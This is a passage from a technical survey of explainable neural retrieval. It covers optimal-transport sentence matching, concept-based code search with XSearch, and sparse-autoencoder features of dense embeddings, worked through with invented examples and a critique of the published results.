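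| Requirement | Function header | Loop | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| merge two dictionaries | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| overwrite existing keys | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The total cost is 0.4/3 + 0.5/6 + 0.7/6 + 0.1/3, or about 0.37.

This plan is a poor explanation. It links overwriting to the loop because every line has to be matched to something. It also doesn't link merging to its best match, the assignment, because overwriting has used up that line's mass.

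The plan has four non-zero entries out of six. There is always an optimal plan with at most $n+m-1$ non-zero entries. For two news articles with 31 sentences each, such a plan uses at most 61 of the 961 possible pairs. If $n=m$ and all the masses are equal, there is also an optimal plan that matches each part to exactly one part of the other text, which would give 31 matches for these articles.

### Limiting the number of matches

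Swanson and colleagues use that last result to get shorter explanations. They add dummy points or replicas until both sides have the same number of points, give all points equal mass, and solve the usual problem. Matching a part to a dummy adds nothing to the objective, so a dummy can absorb a part that should stay unmatched. A replica is a copy of a real part, which allows that part to match more than once. Afterwards they discard the matches that involve dummies.

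In the example, adding one dummy requirement gives each side three points. The optimal one-to-one plan matches merging with the function header, overwriting with the assignment, and the dummy with the loop. If each matched pair counts as 1, the cost is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the points kept their actual masses, a longer document would have more points with less mass each, so a ranker would have to correct for length.

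The exact-$k$ version limits the number of matches to $k$ by adding $m-k$ dummies to the smaller side and $n-k$ to the larger. For $k=1$, the example needs two dummy requirements and one dummy line, giving four points on each side. One real requirement can match the dummy line at zero cost, and the other must match a real line. The lowest-cost choice is to match overwriting with the assignment, at a cost of 0.1. This version works only if all real costs are above zero. Otherwise, the solver might return more than $k$ real matches.

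A third version lets any part stay unmatched. Good matches must have negative costs, or every part would be matched to a zero-cost dummy, so Swanson and colleagues use the negative cosine as the cost. A requirement with a negative cosine to every line then gets no match. The cut-off is low, since even a cosine of 0.05 gives a lower cost than a dummy.

Swanson and colleagues tested these versions on finding related technical forum posts and related news articles. They compared the versions with attention models, which give every pair of sentences a weight. The table shows how many pairs each model used on average.

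| Model | Forum posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 23 | 637 |
| Sparse attention | 19 | 330 |
| Plain transport | 8 | 48 |
| One-to-one transport | 4 | 19 |
| Exact-$k$ transport | 2 | 6 |

With $k$ set to 2 for forum posts and 6 for news, the accuracy of exact-$k$ stayed close to that of attention. Eight annotators also rated 270 explanations of forum matches. They found the attention models' pairs more relevant but more redundant, and preferred the exact-$k$ explanations overall.

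Six matching sentences may be enough to recognize two reports of the same event, but for a query with several requirements, $k$ has to be at least the number of requirements. With $k=1$, candidate A's score would depend only on its best match, probably the one for merging, and its failure to overwrite would not lower the score.

The one-to-one rule has a different problem with code, because one line can satisfy two requirements. The assignment in candidate B both merges and overwrites, but the rule lets it match only one requirement, which raises B's cost from 0.3 to 0.5. With two copies of each line and enough dummies, both requirements could match the assignment, at costs of 0.2 and 0.1. In general, if there are as many copies of each line as there are requirements, every requirement matches its lowest-cost line and the plan is the same as under ColBERT's rule.

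### Computing the plan

Standard methods can solve the transport problem exactly, but training a network requires gradients. Swanson and colleagues therefore subtract a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the plan's entropy, which is high when the mass is spread out. The solution then has the form

$$P_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\epsilon}\,v_j$$

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$ by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until both have the right sums. Each step is a simple matrix operation, so gradients can pass through it. Because the steps are repeated, matching took 1.6 times as long as with attention.

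Because of the entropy term, no entry is exactly zero. Swanson and colleagues count a pair as a match only if its mass exceeds $0.01/(nm)$, so in practice the guarantee of few matches depends on a small $\epsilon$ and on this threshold.

Ties are another exception. If a snippet contains the same line twice, a requirement can match either copy or be split between them with the same score. Swanson and colleagues prove that adding tiny random amounts to the costs almost always leaves a single one-to-one solution, though they rarely needed this in practice. The choice between the copies is arbitrary, so a highlight on the first doesn't mean the second matters less.

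### Learning the costs from lawyers' alignments

Similar wording is a poor guide to which sentences correspond in two court cases. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction*, had legal experts mark the corresponding sentences in pairs of Chinese criminal cases. Their method, IOT-Match, learns costs that make the transport plan reproduce the experts' alignments:

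$$\min_{C}\;\text{KL}\bigl(\hat A\,\|\,A^*(C)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat A$ is the experts' alignment, and $A^*(C)$ is the best transport plan for the costs $C$ when the objective includes an entropy term. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two differ. The problem is called inverse because it infers the costs from an alignment, whereas ordinary transport computes the plan from the costs.

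The cost of a pair has two parts:

$$C=C^s+\epsilon\,C^r,\qquad \epsilon<0$$

$C^s$ is the distance between the sentences' meanings. $C^r$ is 1 if the model assigns both sentences the same legal role (key circumstance, element of the crime or focus of the dispute) and 0 otherwise. Here $\epsilon$ is a negative constant, unrelated to the entropy term, so a shared role favors a match. In one pair of cases, both defendants had forged identity cards, but the first had also crossed a border illegally. The experts linked the two cases' sentences on forgery, an element of the crime in both, and their sentences on the defendants' confessions.

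A sentence pair counts as support for a match between the cases if its mass reaches a threshold, and as evidence against a match otherwise. The threshold makes a large difference. For two cases with 16 sentences each, the average entry in the plan is 1/256, or about 0.004. Yu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 on this dataset. At 0.001, some pairs with below-average mass count as support.

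A language model reads the selected sentences and writes three explanations, one each for a match, a partial match and a mismatch. Another network reads the sentences and the explanations and picks the verdict, whereas Swanson and colleagues' ranking models use the transport cost as the final score. Like the selected sentences in Select-and-Rank, the alignment limits what the last network reads but doesn't show how that network decides.

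Yu and colleagues tested how much the selection matters. Without the written explanations, accuracy was 70.4% with only the selected sentences, 68.8% with all sentences and 65.0% with only the rejected ones. The method tends to select the more useful sentences, but the rejected ones still contain much of the information needed for the verdict.

### Leaving irrelevant text unmatched

Plain transport has to match every part of both texts, including boilerplate. *SCOUT* (Jia, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a text classifier rather than a retrieval model, removes this requirement. It compares short spans of a document with stored examples for each class, called prototypes, and chooses the class with the lowest transport cost. Each prototype consists of real spans from the training texts, so a user can read the matched text on both sides.

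SCOUT replaces the fixed sums with penalties. Apart from an entropy term, it solves

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}T_{ij}+\rho_1\,\text{KL}(r\,\|\,a)+\rho_2\,\text{KL}(c\,\|\,b)$$

$T$ is the plan, and $r$ and $c$ are the masses it moves from each document span and to each prototype span. The constants $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ control the penalty for deviating from the intended masses $a$ and $b$. This is called unbalanced optimal transport.

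A simplified version shows how a span drops out. Without the entropy term and the penalty on the prototype side, each document span sends its mass to its cheapest match, at cost $C_i$. The mass $t_i$ that it sends minimizes

$$C_i t_i+\rho\left(t_i\log\frac{t_i}{a_i}-t_i+a_i\right)$$

Setting the derivative $C_i+\rho\log(t_i/a_i)$ to zero gives

$$t_i=a_i\,e^{-C_i/\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.2, a span with a cost of 0.1 sends 61% of its mass and one with a cost of 0.9 sends about 1%, so a span can be partly unmatched.

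When Jia and colleagues switched SCOUT to ordinary transport, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.5%, and its average explanation grew from 14.3 tokens to 19.8. The explanations are short mostly because a separate penalty discourages long and scattered ones, since removing that penalty doubled the average length to 28.4 tokens.

SCOUT misclassified a positive review of a dive bar as negative. The reviewer had praised the bar's greasy food and grungy customers, but SCOUT matched those descriptions to training snippets such as "overpriced and greasy". The matches show where the classification went wrong, although a person has to know about dive bars to recognize the mistake.

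A retrieval model would need to treat the query and the document differently. Most lines of a long file can stay unmatched without harm, but an unmatched requirement in the query is a fault. A designer could therefore penalize unmatched parts of the document weakly and unmatched parts of the query strongly.

### Averaging over the concepts in a query

XSearch, the code search model by Liu and colleagues, goes back to the simpler best-match rule but applies it to larger parts. It groups the important tokens of a query into $K$ concepts and represents each concept by the average $h_k$ of its tokens' embeddings. Each line of code gets an average embedding $e_l$ in the same way. The score is

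$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{l}\,\cos(h_k,e_l)$$

where $c$ is a candidate piece of code. Several concepts can match the same line, so B's assignment can count for both merging and overwriting.

Liu and colleagues' model found two concepts in the dictionary query. The example below splits off "in place" as a third concept, and its cosines are invented.

| Concept | A | B | C |
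|---|---|---|---|
| merge two dictionaries | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| in place | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| overwrite existing keys | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Relevance score | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

A and C get the same score, as they might from a single-vector retriever. But the programmer can now see that A fails on overwriting and C fails on working in place. Each row also identifies the line of code that its number is based on.

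### Does a high score require every concept?

Because this rule takes an average, code can score highly without matching every concept in the query, contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim that it "must address all query concepts to score highly". For example, a candidate with cosines of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 for three concepts averages 0.73 and ranks above one with 0.70 for all three, although the first probably lacks one of the requirements.

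The problem gets worse as queries get longer, because each concept counts for only $1/K$ of the score. A candidate that scores 0.30 on one concept and 0.95 on all the others averages 0.63 with two concepts, 0.82 with five and 0.89 with ten. If the model merges all the concepts into one, as happened in 22.6% of the 93 failures that Liu and colleagues analysed, the rule doesn't check separate requirements at all.

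Liu and colleagues' own example also contradicts the claim. They report that both candidates for the dictionary query get high similarity because both merge dictionaries, and that B merely scores higher. The rule gives some credit for every concept, which makes it harder for a candidate to win on one strong match alone, but it doesn't require a candidate to match all of them.

Other ways to combine the cosines are stricter:

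| Rule | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The product puts the even candidate ahead of the one with 0.30, but not ahead of the one with 0.40. A missing concept lowers the score more, but doesn't rule the candidate out. The product also needs positive numbers, since two negative cosines would multiply to a positive score. The minimum always ranks the candidate with the strongest weakest match first, and its explanation is a single row of the table. But it ignores the other matches, so three cosines of 0.41 would beat 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40.

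Unbalanced transport could be even more lenient than the average if it applied the simplified penalty above to the query. A requirement with mass $a_k$ and cost $C_k$ would then add

$$\rho\,a_k\left(1-e^{-C_k/\rho}\right)$$

to the total, which can never exceed $\rho\,a_k$. With $\rho$ at 0.2 and equal masses, the candidate with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 has a total cost of 0.09 and the even candidate 0.16. The gap is wide because a complete miss costs little more than a mediocre match.

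Strict rules have a drawback too, because some queries contain a concept that even the right answer doesn't satisfy. This caused 32.3% of the failures that Liu and colleagues analyzed, more than any other cause. One query mentioned "relevant SQL info", which had no counterpart in the correct code. When they replaced the phrase with a description of what the code does, the code's score rose considerably. They defend the low score in such cases, arguing that a confident wrong result can mislead a developer more than no confident result.

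That defence makes sense for a tool that hides low-scoring results, but it doesn't help the ranking. The superfluous concept can change the order because it doesn't lower every candidate's score equally. Each candidate gets the cosine of its closest line, and a long snippet has more lines that might match. The correct code might get 0.30 for the concept and an incorrect one 0.60 by accident. With three concepts, averaging reduces this gap to 0.10, but under the minimum it could determine the entire order. Cosines of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 can describe either a candidate that lacks something important or the right answer to a badly worded query, and no formula that uses only those three numbers can distinguish the two.

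### A line for every concept

XSearch takes a maximum over lines, so it always finds a closest line, even for a requirement that no line satisfies. BM25, by contrast, gives a missing word zero points, and COIL can leave a word without a match. For candidate A and "overwrite existing keys", the closest line is probably the one that adds a key only if it isn't already there. A programmer will notice the fault by reading the highlighted line, but will choose the wrong code if they take the highlight as confirmation.

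Showing only matches above a minimum cosine would help. Liu and colleagues use such a threshold when they compare XSearch's alignments with the annotated ones, but it isn't part of the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool could report that it found no line in A that overwrites existing keys.

This works only if unmet requirements have low cosines, which isn't guaranteed. The line that skips existing keys is about the same subject as the requirement, so a network could easily place them close together. If their cosine were 0.75 instead of 0.35, A would tie with B at an average of 0.83. If it were 0.90, A would beat B under the average, the product and the minimum. The explanation would then show the line that breaks the requirement as evidence that A meets it.

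## Finding the concepts and training the model to align them

The model's training determines whether a line that skips existing keys gets a low cosine for "overwrite existing keys". CodeSearchNet, a standard dataset for code search, pairs functions in six programming languages with their comments, which serve as queries. Each pair matches a query to a whole function, so a model can't learn directly from it which line does what. Liu and colleagues keep these pairs and add labels for the concepts in each query and the code that implements them.

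### What counts as a concept

They define a concept as the query tokens that state one requirement, which can't be split into smaller requirements. A concept normally contains an action or an entity, and may contain modifiers, which are constraints or attributes. For example, "delete existing collection" is one concept with an action, a modifier and an entity, while "open file handle" has only a modifier and an entity. Each query token can belong to at most one concept.

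In the dictionary query, "overwrite existing keys" is clearly a concept. "In place" is only a constraint, so under this definition it belongs with "merge two dictionaries". This grouping makes it harder to see what is wrong with candidate C, which merges correctly but returns a new dictionary. The model compares C's lines with one embedding for the whole phrase "merge two dictionaries in place", and C matches most of that phrase. The programmer would see a slightly lower cosine for merging instead of a separate row for the missed constraint.

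### Labels from a language model

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would be too expensive, so Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It works in three steps:

1. It assigns each query token to a concept or to none.
2. It splits the code into units, usually single lines, and describes each in plain language.
3. It links each concept to the units that implement it.

The descriptions make the third step easier because their wording is closer to that of a query than the code is. For example, one description is "Assigns each value from the second dictionary to the first." A unit can implement several concepts.

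A program then checks that the output has the correct format and that every concept and piece of code appears word for word in the original. If a check fails, the LLM gets the error message and starts again, up to five times. The prompt and the list of checks are on the XSearch website, on a page titled *Label Augmentation with Assertion*, which says the prompt is for o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. The paper reports that 73% of pairs passed at the first attempt, which matches the page's figure for Python. The page's figures are 59% for PHP and 68% for all six languages together.

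None of these checks tests the meaning, so an output that linked "overwrite existing keys" to the function header would pass. One check conflicts with the definition of a concept, because it rejects any output with fewer than two concepts. "Removes an environment variable", a description from CodeSearchNet, has one action and one entity, so it should be a single concept. The LLM has to split it anyway, perhaps into "removes" and "environment variable", and code that sets an environment variable then matches one of the two.

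To check the meaning, two developers reviewed 1,000 labelled pairs per language, judging whether the concepts followed the definition and whether the linked code reasonably matched them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This means the developers applied the same standard, but it doesn't show how many labels they found correct, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to have removed every error of meaning. XSearch's main project page, *Explainable Semantic Code Search*, lists 925,362 pairs in the dataset, so a 5% error rate would mean about 46,000 pairs with faulty labels. Reviewing finished labels is also more lenient than labelling from scratch, since a reviewer can easily accept a plausible link and overlook a missing one.

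### Learning which tokens matter

When somebody searches, there is no LLM to find the concepts, so the retriever has to learn to do it. Liu and colleagues start from GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code with 125 million parameters, which gives each token an embedding $h_i$. A small added layer, the highlight head, turns the embedding into a probability that the token belongs to a concept:

$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

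Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Queries and code have separate heads. For code, the model also adds an embedding for the token's syntactic type, which is one of 20.

The training objective for these heads is a focal loss:

$$L_{\text{high}}=-\sum_i\alpha_i\,(1-r_i)^{\gamma}\log r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which is $p_i$ if the token belongs to a concept and $1-p_i$ otherwise. Without the factor $(1-r_i)^\gamma$, this would be a weighted version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The factor shrinks the loss for tokens that the model already classifies well. Suppose "overwrite" belongs to a concept. Under cross-entropy, the loss at a probability of 0.4 is about 9 times the loss at 0.9. With $\gamma$ at 2, the value that Liu and colleagues use, the ratio is about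 313.

Liu and colleagues chose this loss because most tokens belong to no concept, and many easy cases could otherwise dominate training. The weight $\alpha_i$ could favour the rarer class, but they set it to 0.5 for both classes.

### Pulling a concept towards its code

The second loss trains the embeddings to match. The model represents a concept by the average of its tokens' embeddings, and the linked code in the same way. Let $u_a$ be the cosine between concept $a$ and its own code, and $v_{a,b}$ the cosine between concept $a$ and the code for some other concept $b$, called a negative. The loss is

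$$L_{\text{align}}=\sum_a-\log\frac{e^{u_a/t}}{e^{u_a/t}+\sum_b e^{v_{a,b}/t}}$$

The loss is small when the concept is much closer to its own code than to any negative. The temperature $t$ is 0.1, which makes the closest negatives count most. Suppose "overwrite existing keys" has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the assignment line, 0.75 with one wrong line and 0.20 with another. The loss is 0.48, and nearly all of it comes from the first wrong line, whose term in the sum is 245 times as large as the other's. If training lowers that line's similarity to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.02.

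The total loss is an equally weighted sum of this loss and the two highlight losses, one for queries and one for code. It has no term for the relevance score of a whole snippet. Instead, the model learns to match concepts with code, and snippets are ranked by averaging each concept's best match.

### Choosing the negatives

Some negatives come from other concepts in the same pair and some from other pairs in the same batch of 32. Many are too easy to teach the model anything. Others are wrong as negatives, because another function may well contain a line that overwrites existing keys. Liu and colleagues therefore rank the negatives by

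$$\text{score}_b=\cos\bigl(f(a),f(C_b)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(g(a),g(d_b)\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the model in training, $C_b$ the negative's code, and $d_b$ the LLM's description of that code. The reference model $g$ is an existing network for comparing sentences, which stays unchanged. A high score means that the retriever finds the code similar to the concept although the description suggests otherwise. The 50 negatives with the highest scores enter the loss.

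The table applies this to "overwrite existing keys", with invented cosines.

| What the negative's code does | Retriever | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces old settings with new ones | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Overwrites a file | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Adds a key only if it is missing | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The method works as intended for the first two rows, giving low priority to code that overwrites old values and high priority to code that only shares a word with the query. But the third row, which is the fault in candidate A, also gets low priority. Models that compare sentences often rate two statements about the same subject as similar even when they contradict each other.

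A low-priority negative may still be used, because the selection is not very strict. The labels contain at least two concepts per query, so if every concept has linked code, a batch contains at least 64 pieces of code. Each concept then has at least 63 negatives, and the loss uses 50 of them. A bigger obstacle is that the batch rarely contains such a line. The concept's own function won't contain one, since that function is the right answer, and the 31 other functions are drawn from a large collection, so they rarely will either. The training therefore does little to separate a requirement from code that violates it. A designer could ask the LLM for slightly altered versions of the correct code, such as one that skips existing keys, and use those as negatives.

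### From a new query to a ranking

After training, the model keeps the query tokens with a highlight probability above 0.4, then groups them by repeatedly merging pairs of clusters whose average embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Each remaining cluster is a concept.

Code doesn't need clustering because it is already divided into lines. The model drops any line without a highlighted token and represents each remaining line by the average of all its tokens, highlighted or not.

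The clustering threshold conflicts with the training when one line implements two concepts. If both concepts have a cosine of $c$ with that line, the angle between them is at most twice the angle between either one and the line. Their own cosine is therefore at least

$$2c^2-1$$

At $c=0.95$ this is 0.805, which is above the threshold, so the two concepts merge. Two concepts that stay separate therefore can never both match the same line at 0.95 or more. For candidate B, training pulls both "merge two dictionaries" and "overwrite existing keys" towards the assignment line, and the better this works, the closer they come to merging. This may be one cause of the merged concepts among the failures that Liu and colleagues analysed. The *Qualitative Analysis* page on the XSearch project's website shows a Java query about checking whether required properties are set, in which all the highlighted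 words ended up in a single concept.

Errors can also arise at the other steps. The highlight head missed concepts in 11.8% of the analysed failures. In other cases, it highlighted words of little use. For a query that defined a "CancelToken" as an object for cancelling an operation, it highlighted "object" and "operation", which apply to a lot of code.

Another 15.1% of the failures came from imperfect alignment. One query asked for code that stops a scheduler and cancels its pending jobs. The top result had a matching function name and a call to cancel something, while the correct function spread the work over several statements. The model is at a disadvantage here because it is trained to compare a concept with the average of all the code linked to it, which can cover several lines, but in use it compares the concept with one line at a time.

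Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds 0.4 and 0.8 by comparing MRRs on CodeSearchNet's Python test set, although the dataset has a separate validation set for such choices. This biases the reported Python result in XSearch's favour, but probably only slightly, since they tuned only two numbers on nearly 15,000 queries and found similar results for nearby values. Results for the other languages don't have this problem.

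### What each component contributes

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts removed. For two of these versions, the components marked in their results table don't match the description in the text. The table below gives both, with the MRR averaged over the six languages.

| Version according to the marks | Version according to the text | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss only | Same | 0.66 |
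| Highlight loss only | Same | below 0.01 |
| Both losses, negatives from other pairs only | Both losses, all negatives instead of the hardest | 0.65 |
| Both losses, negatives from the same pair only | Same | 0.03 |
| Alignment loss and syntactic types | Both losses, no syntactic types | 0.67 |
| Everything | Same | 0.71 |

The alignment loss accounts for most of the search performance, provided that it includes negatives from other pairs. If all the negatives come from the same pair, the model is trained to distinguish lines within a function but not to distinguish one function from another, which search requires. The highlight loss alone fails because it doesn't train the model to give queries and code comparable embeddings.

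The text and the table's marks differ on whether the fifth row adds the highlight loss or the syntactic types to the alignment loss. According to the text, it adds the highlight loss, which raises the average MRR by only 0.01 and lowers it in three of the six languages, and the types then add another 0.04. According to the marks, the types add 0.01 and the highlight loss 0.04. The text is more plausible, because the model adds the types just before the highlight head, where they would have little purpose without a highlight loss. If the text is right, learning which tokens matter does little for accuracy by itself. The explanation still needs the highlight loss, because without it every token, even "and", counts as part of a concept.

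The third row doesn't show whether choosing hard negatives helps, because that version also lacks the syntactic types, which may account for most of its difference from the full model.

### Is it the design or the labels?

All these versions were tested on CodeSearchNet, the same kind of data as in training. XSearch's main advantage is on out-of-distribution data, and that advantage could come from matching by concept or from GPT-4o's knowledge of code. To test which, Liu and colleagues replaced the LLM's labels with ones derived from GraphCodeBERT's token embeddings. They clustered the embeddings to form concepts and linked each concept to the code line with the nearest average embedding. They kept the rest of the design the same.

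CoSQA+ is a Python benchmark in which a query can have several correct answers. On it, the base model, GraphCodeBERT, had an MRR of 0.020, the score a model would get if its first correct result were always in 50th place. XSearch reached 0.136 with automatic labels, equivalent to about seventh place, and 0.332 with the LLM's labels, equivalent to third place.

Even without an LLM, the design accounts for 37% of the total gain of 0.312, and the LLM's labels account for the other 63%. It is surprising that the automatic labels help at all, since they come from similarities that the base model already computes. They probably help because the pairs themselves are still correct. Even if the automatic procedure links "overwrite existing keys" to the wrong line of B, that line belongs to a function that fits the query, while most of the negatives belong to functions that don't.

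The two percentages are only a rough division. Automatic labelling also produces no descriptions of the code. The reference model needs these descriptions to choose hard negatives, so part of the second step may come from better negatives. There is also no test of a single-vector retriever trained with GPT-4o's labels, for instance by using each concept and its linked code as an extra training pair. If that retriever also reached an MRR of about 0.3, the labels would be enough to account for the result, and the model would need to match by concept only to explain what it retrieves.

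### Training without alignment labels

Swanson and colleagues train their optimal transport models without labelled alignments. The only labels show which texts belong together, so the model has to find useful matches itself. This requires a transport plan that responds smoothly to the costs. An exact plan usually stays the same when a cost changes slightly, then switches abruptly as the change grows, like the choice of sentences in Select-and-Rank.

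The entropy term makes the response smooth. With $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\epsilon}$, the Sinkhorn algorithm repeats two updates:

$$u_i\leftarrow\frac{a_i}{\sum_j K_{ij}v_j},\qquad v_j\leftarrow\frac{b_j}{\sum_i K_{ij}u_i}$$

Swanson and colleagues repeatedly rescale the plan's rows and columns until the numbers settle or a maximum number of rounds is reached. Backpropagation then traces the result back through the rounds to the costs, and from there to the network that produced the embeddings.

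A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the plan more definite. For example, the dictionary query's two requirements, merging and overwriting, can be matched to two of B's lines, the function header and the assignment. With the invented costs from the transport example, merging costs 0.4 with the header and 0.2 with the assignment, while overwriting costs 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. If each requirement and each line has mass 1/2, the cheapest plan matches merging with the header and overwriting with the assignment. When $\epsilon$ is 0.05, 99% of merging's mass goes to the header. When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, only 62% does, which makes the explanation vague.

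This kind of training can reinforce a wrong match. When $\epsilon$ is small and the total cost is the score, a small change in one pair's cost changes the score roughly in proportion to the mass that the plan moves between them, so training improves the score of two related texts mostly by lowering the costs of matches that the plan already uses. If the plan wrongly links overwriting to the loop, training lowers the cost of that link. Only unrelated texts can correct this. When the same kind of link makes their score too good, training raises its cost. Links that reliably occur in related texts will survive, even if a person would consider them wrong.

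### Learning from a few incomplete labels

Yu and colleagues had few expert labels for IOT-Match, their model for legal cases. Their main dataset has 5,000 pairs of cases, 4,000 of them for training. For each pair, experts gave every sentence a legal role, marked which sentences in the two cases correspond, judged whether the cases match and wrote down their reasons. Yu and colleagues expected that the experts had missed many correspondences. In one pair of cases with 16 and 8 sentences, the experts marked only 2 of the 128 possible sentence pairs.

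A model that treated the other 126 as wrong would learn from many false labels. IOT-Match avoids this by solving one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem finds the best transport plan for the current costs, using the Sinkhorn algorithm. The outer problem adjusts the costs so that the plan agrees better with the experts' labels, and training alternates between the two. The measure of agreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

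$$\text{KL}(\hat A\,\|\,A^*)=\sum_{i,j}\hat A_{ij}\log\frac{\hat A_{ij}}{A^*_{ij}}$$

where $\hat A$ is the experts' alignment and $A^*$ the plan. If the experts didn't mark a pair, $\hat A_{ij}$ is 0 and the pair adds nothing to the sum, so there is no direct penalty for matching it.

The plan also can't just copy the labels. In the example, each of the 16 sentences in the first case has a mass of 1/16, so the two marked pairs can hold at most 1/8 of the total. At least 7/8 has to go to unmarked pairs, preferably those with low costs. Yu and colleagues argue that this constraint greatly reduces overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training labels. It also lets the model find correspondences that the experts missed.

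XSearch is more vulnerable to missing labels. If GPT-4o links B's assignment line to merging but misses its link to overwriting, the line becomes a possible negative for overwriting, and training may push the two apart. The reference model reduces this risk because the line's description should resemble the concept.

IOT-Match's loss has a second term that needs no marked correspondences. It lowers the cost between sentences to which the model assigns the same legal role. The model still has to learn the roles from sentences labelled by experts. For a second dataset, on private lending, Yu and colleagues used no marked correspondences and treated sentences with the same tag as aligned. This takes much less work, but a tag identifies only the subject. If one tag covered repayment, a sentence stating that the borrower repaid the loan would count as aligned with one stating that the borrower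 did not.

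## Concepts extracted from trained embedding models

XSearch learns its concepts from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. Other designs take a trained embedding model, leave it unchanged, and search its embeddings for concepts that a person could name. The explanation is built-in if the system then ranks documents by these concepts, and post-hoc if it ranks by the original embeddings and lists the same concepts next to the score.

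### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding of 768 numbers may represent far more than 768 concepts, as long as only a few of them occur in any one text. Each concept would then correspond to a direction, a particular mixture of all the coordinates, which would explain why single coordinates rarely mean anything. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained one on SimLM, a single-vector retriever, using 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. It works like this:

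1. The encoder multiplies the embedding $h$ by a learned matrix, which turns 768 numbers into 24,576, one for each feature.
2. The autoencoder keeps the largest of these activations, on average $k$ per text, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder adds up the learned directions of the remaining features, weighted by their activations, to reconstruct the embedding.
4. After training, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) reads the 30 passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common in at most eight words.

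The first three steps are

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i w_i+b$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction. Training minimizes

$$L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second revives features that have stopped activating. Some autoencoders limit the number of active features with a penalty instead. *Latent Terms* gives the standard form, which replaces the second term with $\lambda\|z\|_1$, a multiple of the sum of the activations.

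The features are described in words only at the last step. Training uses neither these descriptions nor relevance labels, so a feature may not correspond to anything a person would call a concept.

### Listing shared features next to a score

The simplest use of the extracted features is to list those that a query and a document share, without changing the retriever. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM's top results included a passage about immune defences, while the correct passage, about viruses that need a living host, ranked outside the top thousand. The query and the wrong passage both activated a feature that the language model had described as "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle". The correct passage activated a feature for viruses that need host cells, which the query did not activate. Park and colleagues conclude that this is why SimLM scored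 the correct passage too low.

A list of shared features can't fully support that conclusion. Each direction has length 1, so if we leave out the constant $b$, the similarity of two reconstructed embeddings is

$$\hat h_q\cdot\hat h_d=\sum_i z_{q,i}\,z_{d,i}+\sum_{i\ne j}z_{q,i}\,z_{d,j}\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The list covers only the first sum. The second sum would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a 768-dimensional space can have only 768 perpendicular directions, and the autoencoder has 24,576. Suppose the programmer's query activates "overwriting old values" at 0.8, candidate A activates "keeping old values" at 0.9, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. This pair of features adds 0.36 to the similarity, although the two texts share neither one. The original embeddings also contain whatever the reconstruction lost.

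Such an explanation is not aligned under Lobet and Chiaromonte's definition, because the model does not compute its score from the features. It may still be accurate, but its accuracy has to be tested.

*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also explains an unchanged retriever by the features that a query and a document share, but it looks for them in four embeddings for each document. One is the document's own embedding. The other three are estimates of how the retriever would embed a summary of the document, a statement of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. A language model wrote these texts for 11,796 training documents, and three small networks learned to predict the texts' embeddings from the document's own. The explanation includes a feature if the query and at least one of the four embeddings activate it.

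For a question about Marx's account of profit, an ordinary autoencoder found only vague shared features in one passage, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". These describe much better why the passage is relevant, but the passage's own embedding activated only the first, and the retriever uses only that embedding to represent the passage when scoring it.

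To test whether the features matter, Cai and colleagues removed their directions from the document's own embedding and computed the score again:

$$h_d'=h_d-\Pi_S(h_d-b)$$

Here $S$ is the set of shared features, and $\Pi_S$ extracts the part of the embedding that lies along their directions. An embedding can have a component along a feature's direction even if the autoencoder sets that feature to zero, so the test also covers features found only in the other three versions. Removing the shared features' directions lowered the average similarity on all seven datasets, and lowered it more than removing the same number of shared features of the ordinary autoencoder. Keeping only the selected directions raised the similarity. For features active in the document but not shared with the query, removal raised the similarity and keeping only their directions lowered it.

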